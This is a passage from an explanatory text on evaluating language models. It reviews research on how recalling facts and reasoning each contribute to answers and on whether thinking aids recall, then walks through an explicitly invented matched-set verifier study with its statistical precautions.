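Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, using a procedure called KRUX. A source model first answers a science question and writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts "knowledge ingredients" from that reasoning. These are general statements, such as a definition or a mechanism, that make sense without the question. Finally, the model under test answers the same question with these statements placed before it. The researchers repeated each test with the statements in five random orders.

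The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and versions of both that they had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each version was trained on about 460,000 mathematics problems, about 510,000 questions from science and related subjects, or both. The mathematics problems were meant to teach long reasoning without teaching any science.

Adding ingredients from DeepSeek-R1 to the prompt raised the original Qwen model's GPQA score from 35.3% to 47.2%. No Qwen version trained to reason scored above 41.6% without them. The original Llama rose from 28.1% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for its best version trained to reason. Ingredients from a model's own reasoning barely changed its score, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the gains.

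The models trained to reason benefited from DeepSeek-R1's ingredients too:

| Model | GPQA, own ingredients | GPQA, R1's ingredients | MMLU-Pro, own ingredients | MMLU-Pro, R1's ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen trained on mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama trained on mathematics | 36.2% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 69.0% |

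These figures give rough estimates of r and w. GPQA questions have four options, so the scores must first be rescaled to make guessing count as zero. If DeepSeek-R1's ingredients contain every fact a question needs, the rescaled score with them estimates w, and the rescaled score without them, divided by w, estimates r. For Qwen, training on mathematics raised w from about 0.30 to 0.38 and r from about 0.42 to 0.51. For Llama, it raised w from 0.25 to 0.38 and r from 0.22 to 0.39. The estimates of r for Llama are especially uncertain, because its score with its own ingredients was only four points above guessing. But the estimates suggest that training on mathematics improved the recall of science facts as well as the working.

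Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion more directly. The original Qwen model scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when they gave it ingredients from the reasoning of its mathematics-trained version, and 59.0% when they gave it ingredients from its own reasoning. The mathematics-trained model had apparently not learned these facts in training, because both versions did about equally well on questions about them (72% and 73% for the GPQA ingredients). Training seems to have made the model better at bringing up relevant facts that it already had. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so they show that the original model could recognise the facts but not that it could recall them.

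A more serious doubt is whether the ingredients contain only knowledge, since they come from reasoning that ended in an answer. Li and colleagues manually checked ingredients from 300 samples of reasoning and found none that revealed the answer, but their published examples nearly do. One GPQA question describes a gene therapy and asks which of four structures it doesn't involve. The answer is R-loops, hybrids of RNA and DNA. According to DeepSeek-R1's ingredients, R-loops are not directly involved in the relevant kind of splicing, and another of the four structures is unrelated to it. Someone who knew no biology could use this to reduce four options to two. An ingredient from the original Qwen's reasoning rules out R-loops for this specific therapy.

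Li and colleagues argue that if the ingredients leaked answers, a model's score would change when it received its own ingredients. This check can't detect leaks, because a model that receives its own answer will probably give the same answer again. They also mixed the ingredients for each question with those for five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. But the prompt still contained the ingredients for the question itself, which could reveal the answer. So the gains from KRUX are better treated as an upper limit on what these models lose because they don't know or don't retrieve the facts.

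### Whether thinking helps with simple facts

If training to reason improves recall, writing out reasoning before answering (text that researchers call "thinking") might also help with questions that need only one fact. Reasoning usually helps most with mathematics. When Li and colleagues raised models' reasoning effort, accuracy rose more on science questions containing numbers than on those without. Reasoning may still help with facts, since the step-by-step cue described earlier slightly raised accuracy on TriviaQA for all four models tested. But studies of simple factual questions seem to contradict one another.

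In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) made 14 models think for longer on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. They raised the effort setting or the thinking budget or, for open models, added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. Accuracy didn't rise consistently for most models. For example, o4-mini's thinking became more than eight times as long with almost no change in accuracy. The main exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models, which had been running out of budget before they finished thinking.

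Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers. Most models had instructions to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points at higher effort. It had declined to answer 95% of the newly wrong questions at low effort.

These comparisons are between some thinking and more thinking. When Zhao and colleagues compared some thinking with none, most models improved. The table shows their results on SimpleQA. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the share of attempted answers that were right.

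| Model | Correct, no thinking | Correct, some thinking | Right when attempted, no thinking | Right when attempted, some thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 tokens of thinking, so it must have already stored some of the facts it had previously missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by almost ten points, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted hardly changed. Most of its gain may have come from answering questions it would otherwise have declined, possibly including some whose answers it could already recall. A study that reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish better recall from answering more questions.

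*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found larger benefits from thinking when it compared models with and without it over as many as 100 samples. The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA and on EntityQuestions, which asks for things such as a book's author or a person's spouse. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. By this measure, thinking enabled models to produce correct answers that they practically never produced without it.

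Part of such a gain could be luck, since more varied guesses raise pass@k. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which year an inventor entered a hall of fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. A model that always answers 2019 has a pass@100 of zero, while a model that picks at random from ten plausible years, including 2018, has a pass@100 of almost 100%, although it knows no more about the answer. Luck is a less likely explanation on EntityQuestions, where the questions have very many possible answers.

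Calderon and colleagues used a much stricter measure. They counted a fact as known only if most of a model's gradable answers were correct on each of four questions about it, two phrasings in each direction. Lucky guesses are unlikely to meet this standard, yet the strongest models knew 10–20% of the facts only when they could think first. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points when the facts came from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points when they came from popular ones.

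The different comparisons therefore explain much of the disagreement:

| Study | Comparison | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, main experiment | More thinking and less | One correct answer, with no credit for declining | Little consistent change |
| Zhao and colleagues, second experiment | Some thinking and none | The same | Large gain for GPT-5, none for small Qwen3 models |
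| Gekhman and colleagues | Thinking and none | At least one correct answer in up to 100 | Gains for all three models |
| Calderon and colleagues | Thinking and none | Mostly correct answers to all four questions | 10–20% of facts known only with thinking, in the strongest models |

The method of combining samples matters too. Zhao and colleagues also drew 15 answers per question and kept the most common one, which improved accuracy consistently only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Voting can fail to help even when thinking or sampling produces the right answer. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote will almost always choose the wrong one, although the chance that at least one of 15 answers is right (pass@15) is 79%.

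These differences don't explain why thinking clearly helped Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA in Gekhman and colleagues' test but didn't help Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B in Zhao and colleagues'. The smaller models may contain fewer of the facts, but the studies also used different prompts and versions of the questions.

### How thinking might help recall

Thinking can't create information about a fact that the weights lack. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for arbitrary facts, where every candidate answer is equally likely beforehand. Let I be the amount of information about the answer in the trained model, measured with natural logarithms, and m the number of candidates. However long the model thinks and however many samples it draws before settling on an answer,

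chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m.

For a birthday with 365 candidates and I = 0, the chance of error is at least 88%. Blind guessing is actually wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose, but more thinking can't bring the error below it. The theorem doesn't identify which questions have I close to zero, and GPT-5's result suggests that I was well above zero for many SimpleQA questions. It is more useful to study how thinking retrieves information the model already has.

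Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps models answer factual questions. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might let the model infer the fact from others, for example by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself. They reject variety as the main cause, because models built for thinking answered the same question correctly more often when they thought first. They favour retrieval over inference, because thinking recovered far more of the facts a model had encoded than of those it hadn't. As they partly acknowledge, this doesn't fully exclude inference, because a model that has encoded a fact about Oasis has probably encoded related facts too.

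Gekhman and colleagues tested two mechanisms more directly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more text before the answer gives it more steps to find the fact, whatever the text's content. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real thinking raised it to about 28% and 57%, so meaningless text provided most of the gain for single answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the length of the text matters and not just the switch to thinking mode.

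On SimpleQA, the benefit of adding filler grew until the prompt and filler together reached about 2,000 tokens, and declined from about 4,000 onwards. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a little thinking helps but much more brings no further benefit.

The second mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong person with thinking switched off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and got the right one. To test this mechanism, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the model as context with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from thinking and worked considerably better than meaningless text of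 the same length. The facts still helped, though less, after the researchers removed every statement that mentioned the answer.

False facts in a model's thinking may make its answer less likely to be right. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between samples for the same question. Zhao and colleagues describe how such errors can build up, with an example in which gpt-oss-20b suggested that a researcher had won an award "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and then confidently gave that wrong year as its answer.

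This gives a verifier another way to help with recall. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a verifier that checks the facts in the model's thinking against web search and keeps only samples whose facts are all true. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The verifier didn't judge the final answers, but it used outside knowledge from the search results, so the experiment doesn't show that a verifier without such access could do the same.

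### Measuring knowledge dependence for each question

Since thinking can improve recall, r depends on how long the model thinks as well as on the question and the model. The same model may recall a fact when it has 500 tokens to think and miss it when it has to answer immediately. This is a problem for methods that identify reasoning tasks by their gain from thinking. Li and colleagues built a set of 1,260 reasoning questions by keeping those that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Of these, 93% contain numbers. The researchers also examined 80 failures at low effort and attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning. The method probably works for calculations, but if applied to trivia, it would classify questions as reasoning when the model only needs some thinking to recall a fact.

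A better method is to measure how much supplying the fact helps a particular model on a particular question. Let p₀ be its pass rate without the fact and p₁ its pass rate with it. If recall and working multiply,

knowledge dependence = 1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − r.

This gives 0.5 for the knowledge-bound set from the start of this section and 0.1 for the reasoning-bound set. The ratio is more informative than the gain in percentage points, which also depends on w. If a model recalls half the facts but works correctly 20% of the time, supplying the facts raises its accuracy from 10% to 20%. That is a gain of 10 points, compared with 45 on the knowledge-bound set, although half the facts were missing in both cases.

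When a question needs several facts, the researcher should supply them separately as well as together. Suppose a question requires subtracting an engraver's birth date from the date of a battle, and a model recalls each date with probability 0.7 and subtracts correctly 95% of the time. Its pass rate is 47%, which rises to 67% when one date is supplied and 95% when both are. The second date raises the pass rate more than the first only because the first has already been supplied.

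The researcher must keep the amount of thinking the same with and without the fact, and should report it. The experiment should also include a control with irrelevant text of the same length, because Gekhman and colleagues found that uninformative filler can improve recall. With 100 samples in each condition, the standard error of the gain on one question is about 6 or 7 points, so the experiment can detect a gain of 45 points but not a gain of 5. Detecting small effects requires averaging over many questions.

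### Where this measure fails

The measure is uninformative for questions that need only one fact. Telling a model the engraver's birthday and then asking for it tests only whether the model can read the date from the prompt. The pass rate with the fact will be close to 100%, so the question's knowledge dependence will be about 1 − p₀, which the researcher already knew from the base pass rate. Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding is more useful for these questions because the text it gives the model ends before the answer.

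Supplied text can also contain part of the reasoning. If a researcher gives a model the factorisation that solves an algebra problem and calls it a fact, the problem will look knowledge-bound. Text worded in general terms can still have this flaw, as the statement about R-loops shows. It is safer to have someone list the required facts without seeing the answer or any worked solution. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher can also show a model the supplied text and the options without the question. If the model picks the right option more often than it does from the options alone, the text probably gives away part of the answer.

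A text that supplies the facts needed for a problem also tells the model which facts matter, even if it reveals nothing about the answer. A chemist who knows a hundred formulas may fail a problem because the right one doesn't come to mind, and naming it would remove that difficulty. Whether this is a failure of knowledge or of reasoning is partly a matter of definition. Experimenters can measure how much of the gain comes from having the right fact picked out by comparing the model's performance when it gets that fact alone with its performance when the fact is mixed with a dozen others from the same subject.

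Guessing makes dependence look smaller. With four options, a model with r = 0.5 and w = 0.9 that guesses whenever it fails scores 59% when it isn't given the fact and 93% when it is. The formula gives a dependence of 0.36 instead of 0.5, so the researcher has to correct both scores for guessing before applying it. If the model rarely succeeds even with the fact, p₁ is close to zero and the ratio is mostly noise. Supplied text can also interfere with what a model remembers, which is one explanation for why models scored higher on invented names when SynthWorlds supplied the pages.

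The main limitation for studies of verifiers is that the gain is the same whether a fact is missing from the weights or merely hard to retrieve. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. Rewards for other answers might improve retrieval but can't supply a missing arbitrary fact. The same verifier may therefore have very different effects on two questions with a knowledge dependence of 0.9. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs to test whether the weights encode the facts.

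## Building and checking a matched set step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a trained verifier helps a language model more with mathematics than with facts. The researcher has 1,000 short factual questions and 1,000 mathematics problems with short answers. The base model answers each question eight times, the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the researcher picks one accepted answer at random. If the verifier accepts none, the question counts as wrong.

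This study and its results are invented. The procedure combines precautions suggested by the experiments described so far with statistical methods from other fields, and it is not an established standard.

### Hypothesis and answer format

The hypothesis is that selection by this verifier raises accuracy more on mathematics problems than on factual questions the base model is equally likely to get right. The gain from selection depends on the pass rate, so the researcher matches pass rates question by question. The researcher does not match the verifier's error rates, because they are a likely cause of any difference in the gain. If the hypothesis were about the spread of pass rates, the researcher would match only the averages, because matching question by question would remove the difference in spread.

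Both pools should use the same answer format. Here every answer is a whole number, such as the year a company was founded or the number of solutions to an equation, so exact comparison with an answer key works equally well for both. The length limit has to be high enough to fit full derivations.

A model can still guess a whole-number answer correctly, for example by naming a plausible year. To estimate how often this happens, the researcher can score each of the model's answers against the correct answer to a different question on the same topic. If these matches are much more common in one pool than in the other, the researcher should remove the most guessable questions from that pool.

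### Why matched questions drift apart

Suppose a researcher samples ten answers per question and pairs a factual question with a mathematics problem when the model got each right five times. Both seem to have a pass rate of 50%. But if the researcher retests many such pairs, the model might get 48% of the factual questions right and only 40% of the mathematics problems.

This happens if the two pools have the same average but different spreads. Suppose pass rates follow a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution in the factual pool, with most questions near 0 or 1, and a Beta(3, 7) distribution in the mathematics pool, with most problems around 0.3. Both averages are 30%. For a question from a Beta(a, b) pool that the model got right k times out of n,

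expected true pass rate = (a + k) / (a + b + n).

For five right answers out of ten, the estimated pass rate is 5.3/11 = 0.48 for the fact and 8/20 = 0.40 for the mathematics problem. True pass rates of 50% are uncommon in the mathematics pool, so many of the problems with five right answers are slightly harder ones on which the model got lucky, an effect called regression to the mean.

Selecting by score also selects errors in one direction, so lucky and unlucky results don't cancel out, even over many questions. *Regressive research* explains this using studies of unconscious mental processes that pick out participants who seem unaware of something. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would be just as aware as everyone else.

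In the imaginary study, this could make a useless verifier appear to have an effect. Suppose the researcher takes 50% as the baseline for both sets. On retesting, accuracy falls by 2 points on facts and 10 on mathematics, so the verifier seems to help more with facts, by 8 points. For questions answered correctly in one of ten attempts, the expected true rates are 12% for facts and 20% for mathematics, so the verifier seems to help more with mathematics. At three out of ten, both rates are 30%, so no change is expected in either set. The errors might therefore cancel out in the overall average and still make the verifier seem to help with easy facts and hard mathematics.

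Real pools may differ less than these. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is a model's average accuracy, describes pass rates well on many tests. The noise in MATH-500 scores is also consistent with this distribution. The factual pool here follows it with p = 0.3, but the mathematics pool does not, so the mathematics pool is only an illustration. If both pools had this distribution and the same average, questions with equal scores would have the same expected true rate and stay matched. If their averages were 20% and 50%, questions with three right answers out of ten would have expected true rates of 29% and 32%.

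### More samples, shrinkage and a fresh baseline

Taking more samples reduces the drift. The table shows the expected true pass rates of questions that the model got right exactly half the time.

| Samples per question | Facts | Mathematics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 40.0% | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 49.0% | 43.3% | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 49.6% | 46.7% | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 49.8% | 48.2% | 1.6 points |
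| 200 | 49.9% | 49.0% | 0.9 points |

Shrinkage corrects most of the remaining drift without further sampling. The researcher replaces each observed rate with the expected true rate from the formula, which is a weighted average of the observed rate and the pool's average. The observed rate has weight n / (n + a + b). With ten samples, that weight is 91% for facts and 50% for mathematics. A mathematics problem with five right answers then pairs with a fact that has four, because their expected rates are 40% and 39%.

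The researcher has to estimate a and b from the data. The spread of observed rates alone would be misleading because it includes sampling noise. In the mathematics pool, observed rates from ten samples have a variance of 0.038, half of which is noise. Wang tested a correction for this kind of noise on MATH-500, using five answers per question to estimate how much the true difference between two models varies across questions. Without the correction, the estimated variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

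In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit the distribution directly to the counts of right answers. They use a mixture of up to four beta distributions and choose the number with a criterion that penalises complexity. From five samples per question, they estimated two measures of performance over 60 attempts. On a test with 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they treated each observed rate as the true one. On sets of 30 mathematics problems, the average error was 4.8 points, so the method probably works better with large pools.

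They tested only reasoning benchmarks, and a pool of factual questions may be harder to fit if many of the facts are missing from the model's weights. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier claim that a single beta distribution is too inflexible even for ordinary pass rates. The researcher should therefore compare the fitted distribution with the observed counts, particularly the number of questions the model never answered correctly.

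Shrinkage improves the match, but the baseline for measuring gains should come from fresh samples. After choosing the pairs, the researcher sets aside the samples used to choose them and tests the base model again. Luck in the new samples is unrelated to which questions were chosen, so it doesn't bias the gains. But fresh samples can't repair a bad match; in the example with ten samples and no shrinkage, they would show starting points of 48% and 40%.

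Researchers who evaluate public policies face the same problem but usually can't take fresh samples. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, examined a study of whether schools' mathematics scores fall after a principal leaves, which had matched those schools with others that had similar earlier scores. Such matching also makes the schools more alike in unmeasured ways, especially if the scores are reliable, but it introduces regression to the mean. Ham and Miratrix concluded that matching probably reduced the overall bias in that study. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, report that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

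Controlling for the noisy baseline in a regression does not replace these remedies. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* discusses studies that compare the improvement of children who had equal scores before a training programme. Children with equal scores can have unequal abilities, so the comparison can be wrong even after adjusting for the baseline score.

### Setting the tolerance

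In the imaginary study, the researcher samples 50 answers per question, or 100,000 in total, and shrinks the observed rates. The researcher then pairs each fact with the closest unused mathematics problem if their estimates are within a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

A tolerance limits the difference between estimated pass rates, but the true rates can differ by more. With 50 samples each, if a fact and a mathematics problem both have an estimate of 30%, there is only about a 44% chance that their true rates are within 5 points of each other. Over 300 pairs these errors largely cancel out, so the average true rates of the facts and the problems differ by around half a point, even though many individual pairs are poorly matched.

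The tolerance should be tighter for hard questions. Suppose the verifier accepts 88% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Raising the pass rate from 30% to 35% changes the expected gain from selection by less than one point, but raising it from 5% to 10% changes the gain by about 7 points. A tolerance of 2 points would be safer for pass rates below about 20%.

The researcher should also report the signed difference in difficulty separately for hard, medium and easy pairs. The factual pool has many more very hard questions than the mathematics pool, so the factual questions in the hardest pairs will tend to be slightly harder than the mathematics questions they are paired with. An average that ignores the sign wouldn't show this.

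The researcher has to set the tolerance before seeing any gains. Trying several tolerances and reporting the one with the largest effect would select for chance variation. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies this problem, known as the winner's curse, when researchers use the same data to choose the best system and report its score.

### Checking the pairs and the verifier

The researcher next checks that the facts are knowledge-bound and the mathematics problems are reasoning-bound. Checking after pairing saves work, because someone has to write out the facts needed for each problem. For the mathematics, the researcher supplies the necessary formulas and definitions and removes problems whose pass rate then rises substantially. For the factual questions, the researcher uses Calderon and colleagues' encoding test instead, and labels facts that fail it but keeps them in the set.

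This check can bring selection error back. If the researcher reuses the original 50 samples to estimate the pass rate without the formulas, a problem on which the model was unlucky in those samples will seem to benefit from the formulas. The researcher therefore needs new samples both with and without the formulas. The baseline for the main experiment then needs another new set, because the researcher has also used the check to choose which problems to keep.

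The researcher measures the verifier's error rates on a separate batch of the base model's answers to the paired questions. Suppose the verifier accepts 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones on facts, and 88% and 25% on mathematics. Applying the formula from the discussion of verifier errors to the range of pass rates in these pairs gives a predicted rise in accuracy after selection from 30% to about 42% on facts and 54% on mathematics. The researcher therefore expects the gain on mathematics to be about 12 points larger because of the verifier's errors alone.

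### How many pairs and how many samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. It also works for differences in gain between paired questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ²/K) / δ².

Here n is the number of pairs, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance of the true difference between pairs. K is the number of times the researcher repeats the selection, and σ² is the noise in a single repetition. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

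Suppose ω² is 0.08 and σ² is 0.4, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 10 points. The study needs 377 pairs with one selection per question, but only 79 with 20 selections per question, each from a new batch of eight answers. Further repetition helps little, because it can't reduce the variation between pairs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly describes questions and samples per question as two separate budgets. If a language model judges whether answers are right, the study needs a third budget for repeated judgements, which are used to estimate the judge's errors. Using whole-number answers and an exact key makes this unnecessary.

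These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. Questions on the same topic often aren't, so the researcher should plan for more.

### Running the experiment and comparing gains

In the invented study, 300 pairs remain after all the checks. For each question, the researcher draws 20 new batches of eight answers, and the verifier picks one answer from each batch. The baseline is the share of all 160 answers that are right, and the accuracy with the verifier is the share of the 20 picked answers that are right. The researcher can use the same batches for both measures because they were not used to choose the questions.

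Before looking at the main result, the researcher can test the procedure on a comparison with no real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model. For matched sets, the researcher treats half of the base model's batches as "before" and the other half as "after", without using the verifier. The gains should be close to zero in both sets. The test could also reveal whether the researcher wrongly used the original samples as the baseline, if the results are broken down by difficulty.

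The table shows the invented results.

| Set (300 questions each) | Baseline | With the verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 30.2% | 41.8% | 11.6 points |
| Mathematics | 29.7% | 54.9% | 25.2 points |
| Difference | −0.5 points | 13.1 points | 13.6 points |

To calculate the uncertainty, the researcher finds each question's gain, then subtracts each fact's gain from that of its matched mathematics problem. The 300 differences average 13.6 points. Miller recommends paired differences because two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting removes much of the noise. The same reasoning applies when the researcher compares accuracy on a question with and without the verifier. Pairing a fact with a mathematics problem removes less noise, because the two have little in common apart from their pass rates.

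Treating all 6,000 selections in each set as independent would give a standard error of about 1 point. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, warns that repeated samples of the same question are not independent, so this estimate is too small. Using one difference per pair raises the standard error to 1.8 points.

Topics raise it further. If several facts concern the same composer, the verifier may know all or none of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. In the imaginary study, each pair belongs to both a factual topic and a mathematical topic. Suppose the standard error is 2.6 points when the researcher groups pairs by factual topic and 2.4 when grouping them by mathematical topic. If few pairs share both topics, the combined standard error is roughly

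√(2.6² + 2.4² − 1.8²) ≈ 3.0 points.

The last term is needed because both groupings include the ordinary variation between pairs. The 95% interval runs from 7.6 to 19.6 points, so the verifier helped more with mathematics. The interval also includes the 12 points predicted from the verifier's error rates, so the study gives no reason to look for another cause. With this much similarity within topics, detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 220 pairs instead of 79.

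### A mixed-effects logistic model

A mixed-effects logistic model can check this result. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer from the type of question, whether the verifier selected the answer, and the combination of the two, which measures how much the verifier's effect differs between mathematics and facts. In the notation of R, a statistics program, the model is:

`correct ~ selected * mathematics + (1 + selected | question) + (1 + selected | pair) + (1 + selected | topic)`

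The terms in brackets let difficulty and the verifier's effect vary between questions, pairs and topics. Without `selected` inside the brackets, the model would treat the verifier's effect as the same for every question of the same type, and the interval would be too narrow. The researcher can avoid counting an answer twice by taking the baseline answers from half the batches and the selected answers from the other half.

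*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how much these terms matter. With six models and 1,497 shared questions, a linear model that allowed only for differences between subjects gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired comparison. Because linear models only approximate right-or-wrong scores, Mandujano Reyes recommends checking them with a logistic model or a rank-based test. He also warns that when clustering is weak, the software may estimate the variation between clusters as zero and so ignore it. R reports this as a "singular fit", and the researcher should look for that message.

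The logistic model will show larger effects than the table. On each question, acceptance by this verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.9 for facts and 3.5 for mathematics. The average accuracies in the table give factors of 1.7 and 2.9, mainly because averaging over easy and hard questions makes the change in odds look smaller. The two analyses agree if both show a clearly larger effect on mathematics.

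To find out whether the verifier helps more with harder questions, the researcher can use the original 50 samples to measure difficulty and the new batches to measure gains. Plotting each question's gain against the same baseline used to calculate it would be misleading, since an unlucky baseline makes a question look harder and its gain larger. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* criticises memory-training studies for correlating people's first scores with their gains. One of these studies reported a correlation of −0.89, which is implausibly strong for psychological tests.

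If the fresh baselines differ slightly, as they do here, the researcher can adjust for the difference. *Statistical matching for conservation science* notes that matching usually reduces differences without eliminating them, and that researchers often follow it with a regression. The half-point difference here is too small to affect the conclusion.

### What pairing leaves out

Pairing discards many questions when the pools have different spreads. With 1,000 questions in each of the imaginary pools, at most about 420 facts can have a partner with the same true pass rate. Most of the others are very hard or very easy:

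| True pass rate | Facts in the pool | Mathematics problems in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 216 | 0 |
| 1% to 10% | 217 | 53 |
| 10% to 60% | 344 | 922 |
| Above 60% | 223 | 25 |

At most 53 of the 433 facts with pass rates below 10% can be matched with a reasoning task, and none of the 216 with pass rates below 1% can. Any facts missing from the model's weights would be among these low-scoring facts, so the 300 matched pairs mostly test facts the model recalls only some of the time.

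Sampling more answers can't make up for the missing questions. Sun and colleagues proved that if an improvement is confined to a range of difficulty with no questions in it, no test can reliably detect it, however many times the model answers questions outside that range. Widening the tolerance would bring back some hard factual questions, but only by pairing them with easier mathematics problems.

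A better solution is to add harder mathematics problems, such as competition problems that the base model almost never solves. Selecting from eight answers would reveal little about these pairs, because the eight would almost never include a right one. The researcher needs to train the model on other questions instead, as in the earlier comparison of facts and problems with no correct answer in 1,000 samples. Facts that still have no partner belong in a separate table with their pass rates, encoding test results and any gains, so that readers can see what the matched comparison excluded.
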